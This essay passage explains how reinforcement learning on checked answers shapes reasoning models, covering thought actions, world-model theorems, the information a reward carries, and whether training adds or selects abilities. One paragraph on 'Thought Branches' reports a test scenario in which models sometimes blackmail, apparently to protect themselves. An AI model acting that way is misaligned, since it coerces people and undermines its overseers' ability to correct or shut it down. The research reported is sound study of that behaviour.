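In a language model, a token is an environment action if it affects how the checker evaluates the response, and a thought action if it doesn't. The number 24 is a thought action in the middle of the working and an environment action in the final answer. The thought state is all the working so far, which for R1-Zero is the text between the two reasoning tags. The tags are also environment actions, because DeepSeek rewarded the model for placing them correctly. The rest of a ten-thousand-token attempt is nearly ten thousand thought actions followed by one short answer.

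The analysis assumes that each thought action leads to exactly one new thought state, which holds for language models because the software always appends the token the model chooses. It also assumes that no reward is negative, since an agent that expected a penalty might think forever to postpone it, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state. Finally, it assumes that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is true of a mathematics problem but not of road traffic.

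### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Hanna and Corrado prove by contradiction that an optimal policy in this model never takes a thought action. Suppose an optimal policy does think in some state. Thought actions give no reward, so after some number k of them the policy must reach a thought state where it acts. Its value at the start is then γᵏ times its value at that later point.

Another policy could take the same environment action immediately and then continue as the original policy would have. This is possible because the thought state affects neither what the environment does nor the rewards it gives. The new policy collects the same rewards k steps sooner. If the rewards are worth 1 at the moment of acting, γ is 0.9 and the original policy thinks three times, skipping the thoughts raises the value from 0.729 to 1. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

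An optimal policy for the divisor problem, then, answers 24 without thinking first. This is possible because the proof allows any assignment of actions to states, including a table that lists the answer to every problem. A real network can do only so much computation before it has to produce the next token, so the best policy it can represent may well need to think. Hanna and Corrado leave agents of limited capacity to future work.

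The proof also assumes that a later reward is worth less. In the training described earlier, a right answer earns 1 whether the working takes a hundred tokens or ten thousand, which amounts to setting γ to 1. Thinking longer then doesn't reduce the reward, and the contradiction disappears. But thinking still can't improve a policy that already gives the best answer to everything.

### When training selects a thought

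To see when training would select a thought, Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, a textbook procedure of which most reinforcement learning methods are looser versions. It scores every possible action by assuming that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards, and then switches to the action with the highest score. The scores are:

environment action a: r(s, a) + γ × (average of v(s′, τ) over the next states s′)

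thought action c: γ × v(s, τ′), where τ′ is the thought state that c leads to

Suppose the current policy takes an environment action in some state, and the procedure replaces that action with a thought. The thought's score, γ × v(s, τ′), must be higher than the score of every environment action, including the one the policy was already taking, which scores v(s, τ). Since γ is below 1, v(s, τ′) must also be higher than v(s, τ). The procedure therefore replaces an action with a thought only if the thought leads to a thought state from which the current policy already does better.

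A new thought state must be worth enough more than the current one to make up for the delay. If the current state is worth 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the new one must be worth more than 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The same applies to every further thought in a chain, and the chain ends when another thought would add too little value.

This is why the starting policy matters so much. If it behaves the same way in every thought state, all thought states have the same value and thinking only wastes time. Thinking can help only if the policy already behaves better in some thought states than in others, and a thought can move it to a better one.

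In a small example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten positions with a goal at the right-hand end. It has two thought states. At the start, it always walks left, away from the goal, in the first state and always walks right in the second. After one round of policy iteration, an agent in the first state has learned to think before walking, which here means switching to the second state. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal when it starts nearby but still switches first when it starts far away. After ten rounds, it always walks right without thinking. The direct route spreads back from the goal because stepping right without thinking saves time only if the agent also acts without thinking at the next position.

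Training uses a limited number of attempts, so it also matters how often the starting policy earns a reward. Hanna and Corrado show that thoughts can help here too. Suppose a model is right 2% of the time when it answers directly and 40% of the time when it first writes a certain kind of working, which it does in one attempt out of ten. Those attempts alone contribute 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% to the overall success rate, twice the rate of answering directly. For a thought to help in this way, the chance of producing it times the chance of success after it must exceed the chance of success without it.

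A base model fits this description well. It may rarely follow the bare question about 360 with the number 24, and do so much more often after the line "360 = 2³ × 3² × 5", because in the text it learned from, correct counts tend to follow correct factorisations. Training can then make the factorisation more likely without teaching the model anything new about divisors. (Whether all the abilities that show up after training were in the base model beforehand is a separate dispute.)

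### Adding numbers and walking to corners

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition in their theorem. They asked eleven small open models to add five four-digit numbers, either directly or after a line of working that gave the correct partial sums. Accuracy was higher with the partial sums in every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 5% to 96%, and Llama-2-7b from 0% to 49%. Tulu-2-7b improved least, from 0.3% to 28.5%.

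The improvement is partly built into the test, because the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves and left a model in the thinking condition only one addition to do. The test shows that these models do better from a good thought state, which is what the theorem requires. It doesn't show how often they would reach that state unaided. It also doesn't show whether training would reinforce the habit, because the experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

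In a second experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A, B or C, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to imitate a player that either output A and headed for the lower right corner or output B and headed for the upper left, and switched between the two at random. The network learned to associate A and B with their corners. Hanna and Corrado then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a sequence the player had never aimed for.

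The agent that had imitated the player and could output letters learned this task much faster than any other. One such agent, once trained, output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. Agents that had not imitated the player never learned the task, even when they could output letters. An agent that had imitated the player but could no longer output letters learned, but slowly. Its own moves served as a substitute for the letters, because after two or three moves down it tended to keep heading for the lower right corner.

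This is a toy example with five runs per agent, and Hanna and Corrado offer it as a proof of concept. But it separates two kinds of learning that are hard to tell apart in a language model. The network learned how to walk to each corner by imitation, and learned when to use each skill by reinforcement learning. The agent settled at about two letters per episode, short of the theorem's optimum of none.

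### Older accounts of computation as action

Researchers treated thinking as a kind of action long before language models. In *Principles of Metareasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1991) asked how a program with limited time should choose what to compute. They valued a computation by how much it is expected to improve the program's final action, minus the value lost by delaying that action. A chess program, for example, should stop analysing a move once further analysis is unlikely to improve its choice enough to justify the extra time. A similar rule ends a chain of thoughts in Hanna and Corrado's model.

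Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) developed the idea in *Selecting Computations* for programs that choose a move by simulating possible continuations. Many such programs picked their simulations with methods designed for choosing among slot machines. Hay and colleagues argued that these methods don't fit, because a gambler wants to win on as many pulls as possible, whereas a simulation matters only for how it improves the final choice. It may therefore be best to simulate a doubtful move. Tokens of working likewise matter only for how they improve the final answer. But a metareasoning program estimates the value of a computation before doing it, while GRPO makes no such estimate and reinforces every token of the attempts that scored above average.

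People also act to help themselves think. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied people playing Tetris, a game in which players turn and shift falling pieces to fit them together. Players often rotated a piece more than its final position required, because seeing it turned on the screen was quicker than imagining it. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions, and called moves that bring the player physically closer to the goal pragmatic actions.

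A partial sum on the page spares a model some work, as a rotated piece does for a Tetris player, and the two are often compared. But if the player has misjudged the shape of a piece, the screen shows the real one. A model that writes down a wrong partial sum only reads the same wrong sum again. It may catch the mistake by redoing the sum, but it gets no correction from outside.

### Chollet's reading of o3

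François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, described reasoning models in terms of search soon after these models appeared. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of these puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that did not reason at length, had scored 5%.

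In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argues that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from human text and retrieves one that fits the prompt. This fails if a puzzle needs a program that nobody has written. He speculates that o3 builds new programs by searching through possible chains of reasoning, possibly guided by a separate evaluator. Each chain would work as a program in plain language that the model itself runs.

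Other researchers thought o3 might be simpler. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports Nathan Lambert's view that o1 and o3 may each be a single language model producing text in the ordinary way, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who called o1 "just an LLM trained with RL". This distinction matters less for single-answer training than it did for o3, because R1-Zero had no separate search program and no evaluator of its reasoning. If it searches, it does so within one stretch of text, by trying an approach, rejecting it and trying another.

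Chollet's more useful point here is that the programs in such a search are written in plain language, so they can't "make contact with reality" the way computer code does when one runs it on the example grids and checks the output. A model has to judge whether they work, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. Single-answer training supplies an outside judgement of the final answer, but only during training and only after the search is over. Chollet also thought that o3 depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, but not all such models do, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any.

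### Does the model intervene on its own reasoning?

A defender of single-answer training could reply that the model does intervene on its own reasoning, because each sentence it writes changes what it writes next. A random draw helps choose each token, so by the earlier argument about randomised experiments, the draw acts as an intervention on the rest of the attempt.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how large these effects are. They used a 14-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs, and chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect attempt, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations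 in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in that sentence's place. A sentence matters if the distribution of final answers differs between the two sets.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked had the largest effects. Recalled facts and calculations mattered less. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives calculations the most weight. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because a calculation may be necessary for the answer even though the model was bound to do it once it had settled on a plan.

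One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the right answer is 19. Repeating the multiplication 5 × 4 wouldn't help, but writing a sentence that leads the model to recheck the first digit would. A search policy is largely a tendency to write such sentences at the right time.

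The effects are real but harder to control than the word "intervention" suggests. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that when they removed a step, the model often wrote the same thing later. They therefore resampled until the idea stopped recurring, and counted the rounds this took. In their test scenario, models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the decision, so a reason that a model writes down is not always a cause of what it does. Planning sentences recurred more persistently and affected the decision more.

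Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail. Sentences they wrote by hand or copied from elsewhere had almost no effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model tended to ignore or overwrite text it would not have written.

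In another experiment, they gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They took reasoning that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, and pasted its opening sentences under the same question without the hint. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So a model's earlier text does influence its later text, often with many sentences each contributing a little.

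These studies show that a thought action has consequences, but single-answer training provides much less information about them than the researchers had. R1-Zero started every attempt from the beginning, so it never had a hundred continuations from the same sentence to compare. It could have learned that turning back helps only from the fact that turning back appeared slightly more often in good attempts than in bad ones, over a very large number of problems. The model in *Thought Anchors* had not gone through this training but only imitated a model that had, so the experiments describe the finished reasoning, not how reinforcement learning produced it.

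The reply is therefore correct, but the main point still holds, because the system the model learns to influence is itself. If it learns that a certain sort of sentence leads to right answers, it has learned how its own later tokens respond to that sentence. This may be very useful, and a habit of checking plans is presumably useful anywhere, but it isn't knowledge of how a lamp or a customer responds.

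### What competence reveals about a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, however an agent is trained, performing well enough requires a model of the world for some kinds of goals but not for others.

By a world model they mean an approximate record of the environment's transition probabilities, P, which give the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They measure goals by depth, the number of sub-goals an agent must achieve in order. An agent has failure rate δ if it achieves every goal up to some depth at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem states that for any depth n above one, such an agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

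√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button lights a lamp seven times in ten, and we want to learn this rate only from a perfect agent's choices. We ask the agent either to press a red switch and then get the lamp to light at most r times in ten presses of the button, or to press a blue switch and then get the lamp to light more than r times. The switches only show which option the agent has chosen. We repeat the question with different values of r.

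| r | Chance of at most r lights | Chance of more than r lights | Switch the agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The agent changes from blue to red at r = 7, so we estimate the probability as 7/10. An agent that didn't know how the button behaves couldn't make these choices reliably. Ten presses correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.145. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take a depth of about 4,200. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore contain a precise model, even if nobody designed it to have one.

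Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and that see the whole state of their environment, which excludes language models on both counts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires a failure rate below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two options at random every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

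Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough if the agent does not act at random. We could ask a perfect agent to get either several lights in a row or one failure. With our button, the chance of three lights in a row is 0.7³ = 34%, which is more than the 30% chance of a failure, while the chance of four in a row is only 24%. The agent would therefore choose three lights over a failure, but a failure over four lights. These two choices alone show that the probability of a light is between 0.68 and 0.72.

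Cifuentes points out that the result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve them by moving at random for as long as it takes. The agent only needs to know which option to choose at the start. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the environment at all.

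### Goals one step deep

Richens and colleagues prove the opposite for goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Even if a policy is optimal for every such goal, we can't use it to put a useful limit on any transition probability. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to light now and has two buttons. It only needs to know which button is more likely to work. It presses the same one whether the chances are 99% and 1% or 51% and 50%, so we can't infer those chances from its choice.

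Single-answer training gives the model a goal of depth one. The model takes one environment action, its final answer, and the goal is the mark that immediately follows. Thought actions don't change the environment, so the goal still has depth one even if the model reasons for ten thousand tokens before answering. The theorem concerns agents that can pursue any immediate goal on request, and a model trained only to get answers right reveals no more about how the world responds than they do.

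Counting every token as an environment action would make the goals deeper, but competence at them would imply only a model of how each token extends the text.

A model trained this way could easily still have a world model. The theorem shows only that success at immediate goals doesn't require one. The obvious source is the text that the base model learned to predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that this text describes many actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it can implicitly teach a model how actions change the world. For example, a model trained on enough repair manuals can predict what happens if someone loosens a certain valve.

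Zhu offers this as a plausible account rather than a measurement. Knowledge from recorded text is also open to the mistake in the game with the prize and the frog. In repair manuals, people who loosen a valve usually know that the water is off. A model that learned from them may expect the floor to stay dry whenever a valve is loosened, and single-answer training on mathematics would never correct that expectation.

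## How much information does a checked answer carry?

A mark on a divisor problem can't give a model any information about valves. Although R1-Zero received about 5.3 million marks, information theory limits how much a model can learn from that many, and the limit is so low that it is puzzling how well the training works.

### The most a mark can carry

Information theory measures the information in a message by how surprising the message is. Someone who gave an event probability p learns log₂(1/p) bits when it happens. A fair coin toss gives one bit, an event with a probability of one in four gives two, and an event that was certain gives none.

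A mark has two possible values. If an attempt has probability p of being right, a 1 turns up with probability p and gives log₂(1/p) bits. A 0 turns up the rest of the time and gives log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. The average is called the entropy of the mark:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the divisor example, two of eight attempts were right, so we take p = 0.25. A mark of 1 then gives 2 bits and a mark of 0 gives 0.415 bits, for an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits. Eight marks carry at most 8 × 0.81, about 6.5 bits. At a success rate of one in a hundred, a right answer gives 6.6 bits, but it is so rare that the average drops to 0.08 bits.

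| Chance of a right answer | Bits per mark | Bits in eight marks, at most | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 16.6 |

The last column shows how much a model could learn from being given the right answer, as it is when it trains on recorded text. As problems get harder, the model learns more from seeing the answer and less from having its guess marked. A model with no idea which of 100,000 words comes next would learn 16.6 bits from reading the word, but almost nothing from being told that its guess was wrong.

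Even 6.5 bits is an overestimate for the divisor problem. It treats the marks as independent, but attempts with the same final answer always get the same mark. If the eight attempts end in four different answers, the checker can return only five patterns of marks, because either one of the four is right or none is. Those patterns carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits about the answer key. The rest of the 6.5 bits comes from the random sampling of the model's answers, which the training software has already recorded.

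### Ord's comparison with text prediction

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn from with the computation needed to produce it. Text prediction gives a model something to learn from at every token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much per token at the start of training. Once it knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. For most of training, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits.

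A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a mark that carries at most one bit of information. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, so by these figures text prediction provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token. The gap is wider for long tasks with tools. Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, and still get at most one bit.

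R1-Zero's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which contained about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. R1-Zero's 5.3 million marks carried at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 660 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photos.

Ord notes that these are upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information it receives, and a reward that gives partial credit could carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since much of the text on the internet is of little use. His best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds anyway because it teaches a narrow range of tasks in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore hypothesizes that newer models will show fewer abilities that nobody trained them for.

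Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning yields small gains for the computation it uses. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord analyses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models and finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of answering typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The low number of bits per token doesn't explain this by itself. A fixed shortfall in information per token multiplies the computation needed for every level of performance by the same factor, but it doesn't change how much performance improves with a further hundredfold increase.

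### How small a change is enough?

If training provides so few bits, a small change to the weights should be enough to store them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this prediction with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is their width. At rank 1, the smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers for a model with 8 billion weights.

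The researchers trained such a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The marks could carry at most 320,000 bits, or about one bit for every ten trainable parameters. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights. When the researchers instead trained models to imitate large sets of written examples, low-rank LoRA did worse than training all the weights, apparently because it had too few parameters to store the information in the examples.

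Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the correction much further, until training adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With these, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training involved about 90,000 attempts, so the final correction could hold only about one bit for every 430 attempts.

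It is less clear how much training the 13 numbers improved the model, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and as 88.2%, a figure from earlier work, in another. The gain could therefore be 15 points or only about 3. Their results on harder material are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training only 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all its weights, so training 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's earlier training had included similar problems.

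Small corrections also work outside mathematics. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also covered programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their corrections compressed to about a fifteen-thousandth of the size of ordinary LoRA's and kept 84–97% of its performance. But they first trained a larger correction with reinforcement learning and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an adapter with less than half a percent of a model's weights can match a version trained with reinforcement learning. These results show that the outcome of training can be stored in very little space, though finding that outcome may take more.

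By contrast, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that rank-1 LoRA left a 1.5-billion-weight model at its starting score of 40.5%, while rank 32 reached 42.5% and full training 44.9%. Some of this may be noise, since rank 16 did better than rank 32. Yin and colleagues also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for every method in their main comparison, and tried only lower rates in further tests. But Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full training. The model was also small, and Morris and colleagues found that small models need larger corrections.

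A more basic problem is that a small correction may be enough even when many bits arrive. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a Stanford course project, compared ordinary marks with a reward on every token, based on the probability a larger model assigned to that token. If the number of bits determined the size of the correction needed, the per-token reward should have required a higher rank, but rank 1 matched full training with both. The runs were short, so even the richer reward might not have filled a rank-1 correction. Still, success at rank 1 doesn't prove that little information arrived. The proof that a mark carries at most one bit comes from the formula.

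### Why a few bits might be enough

In Gernitis, each run had 100 steps of 16 attempts, so the marks on those attempts carried at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems still rose from 37.5% to about 52%.

Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation. A model learning from a written solution has to predict every word, including whether the author wrote "so" or "hence", and nothing shows it which words matter for getting 24. A mark carries far less information, but that information is about success. Over many attempts, the features of the working that go with right answers build up in the weights, while incidental features tend to cancel out.

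On this view, comparing the total information from text prediction and from marks is misleading, because most of what text prediction teaches has no bearing on any particular task. A model that already solves a quarter of the problems may need only a slight correction, and the marks indicate its direction. This would explain why a few training steps can produce large gains. It would also explain why nobody teaches a model English by marking its guesses, since learning a language takes far more bits than marks can provide.

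The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. With 13 trainable numbers, the Qwen model reached 83% on GSM8K by learning from written solutions and 91% by reinforcement learning. With 120, it reached 84% and 95%. In Gernitis's runs, the reward on every token provided far more information than the marks, but accuracy reached only about 43%. That comparison is confounded because the larger model tended to write long solutions, and the models that learned from it often hit the length limit.

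Zhu and colleagues found the reverse. Their tiny corrections earned 10% higher rewards when trained on a teacher model's feedback on every token than when trained on marks alone. But the teacher had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, so its feedback was probably much more relevant. The two results are consistent if relevance matters more than quantity. However, nobody in these studies measured which bits of a text bear on a task, and Morris and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis.

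### Bits from a mark and bits from an experiment

Whether bits come from acting on anything is a separate question from how many arrive and how useful they are for solving problems. In the game with the prize and the frog, a thousand recordings of the expert carry a thousand bits, because each shows which of two equally likely boxes the expert opened. But the recordings couldn't reveal whether a stagehand was slipping the prize into the chosen box.

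Suppose the learner thinks there is a 1/2 chance that there is a stagehand, and it opens a box at random. It finds a frog only if there is no stagehand and it picks the wrong box, so the probability of a frog is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The result therefore carries H(0.25) = 0.81 bits, the same as the mark on one attempt at the divisor problem. A frog rules out the stagehand, and a prize raises the probability of a stagehand to 2/3. The mark shows only whether an answer matches the key.

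An argument from Thinking Machines helps identify what the information in a mark is about. Each attempt changes the weights by the product of the gradient, a long list of numbers specifying how to make the attempt more probable, and the advantage, a single number. Because the model wrote the whole attempt itself, the gradient depends only on the problem, the current weights and the random draws. Only the advantage depends on the unknown rule that turns answers into rewards, so the update can't carry more information about that rule than the advantage does, however many weights it changes. In single-answer training, the rule is just a comparison with the answer key, so the information is about the key.

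This supports part of the claim that single-answer training gives a model almost no interventional experience. During training, R1-Zero received nothing from outside except the wording of the problems and the marks on its answers. It could therefore learn at most 5.3 million bits from the marks about how the world responds to its actions, a tiny amount compared with what its base model got from text.

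But a low upper limit doesn't show that the amount of information is close to zero. Someone who could run 5.3 million well-chosen yes-or-no experiments on valves, lamps and customers would learn a great deal about all of them. The argument for "almost none" depends on what determines the marks. The number of bits only limits how much the exceptions, such as faulty answer keys, could add.

Counting bits per token could even give the wrong ranking. By Ord's measure, a model that uses a million tokens to call tools and then gets one mark receives less information per token than one that answers a mathematics question after ten thousand. But the first model also reads what the tools return. The software computes the gradient from text that includes those results, so the update can carry information about the tools that the limit on the mark doesn't cover. Thinking Machines also note that the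 limit of about one bit per attempt may apply only to methods like the ones used here. An agent that learned to predict what it observes could learn much more from each attempt, but in single-answer training it would have only the mark to predict.

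## Does the training add abilities or select among existing ones?

A few bits of reward information can change a model's behavior a lot if they only have to select among abilities it already has. Researchers disagree about whether single-answer training also adds new ones. If it mainly raises the odds of reasoning the base model could already produce, then the model's knowledge of cause and effect came from the text it was trained on beforehand. The source of that knowledge is less obvious if single-answer training creates abilities the base model lacked.

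### Accuracy and reach

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows how many problems a model can solve at all if it gets plenty of tries. If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

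Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to 0.01%, perhaps because the first problem can be solved with algebra and the second only by listing cases one by one, which the model now hardly ever tries. The average success rate over the two problems rises from 15.5% to about 40%.

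| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 49.9% |
| 16 | 57.3% | 50.1% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer, but it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem, while the base model can solve both.

In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and working out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success. Two of the eight attempts at the divisor problem were right. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those eight attempts, 15 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

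### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The mathematics comparison covered several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one of Meta's Llama models. The trained versions scored higher at small k on all six tests, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Programming and picture-based problems showed the same pattern.

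They also ran GRPO themselves on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, with 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

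Training more than quadrupled the model's accuracy on the training problems, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 58 out of 2,000. On the test problems, that number fell by about 43 out of 821. These losses are small compared with the gains, and most users would accept them. The more important result is that training didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, even among those it had practised.

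The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained version missed four that its starting model solved, and solved one that the starting model missed.

By contrast, a small Qwen model distilled from R1, meaning that it learned to imitate the stronger model's solutions, beat its base model at every k. A written solution can contain steps the model would not have thought of, whereas a mark can only approve or reject steps the model wrote itself.

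Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a formula that helps explain this. If the checker never makes mistakes and p is the chance of a right answer, GRPO raises p at a rate proportional to

[p × (1 − p)]^(3/2)

The speed of learning is 0.125 at p = 1/2 and about 0.001 at p = 1/100, which is roughly 127 times slower. At p = 0, learning never starts. When several kinds of solution are correct, the one that was most likely at the start displaces the others, which would explain some of the lost variety.

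The formula has two weaknesses as an argument that training can't add abilities. It treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any skill that a model learns on one problem and uses on another. And a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so every solution is trivially "in" the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Their claim is about what a model can solve within a few hundred or a thousand attempts, so it depends on the cutoff chosen.

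The 2026 replication *What Broke & Why* is weaker evidence than it sounds. It concludes flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand what a model can do, and reports that training raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the loss is a single problem.

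### A few borrowed tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for the gain from training. They ran a 4-billion-weight base model and its GRPO-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token, and everywhere else they used the base model's. This mixture scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%.

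Forcing the base model to open its solutions with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2% and produced about a third of the full gain. The trained model's later token choices also contributed, since the score reached only 14.7% when the researchers kept the opening but filled the later positions with the base model's most likely token.

So training does something more specific than making the base model's most likely choices more frequent. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a sampling method that makes likely texts even likelier, and it brought no consistent gain on AIME problems. The results fit the idea of a search policy, since the base model could carry out most of the reasoning once the trained model had picked the turning points. But the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have picked them reliably itself.

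### Training on one problem, or on wrong marks

If training mostly selects among existing abilities, it may not need many problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model on one problem, repeated to fill every batch, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

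Training on just one other problem from the same set worked about as well. This problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, and the base model could nearly solve it already. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7 to one decimal place, but the answer key lists 12.8. The base model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. During training, the model's accuracy on this problem levelled off within 100 steps, while its test accuracy kept improving for more than a thousand. By step 1,860, its working on the sail problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, but on test problems its working was still readable and about 74% of its answers were right.

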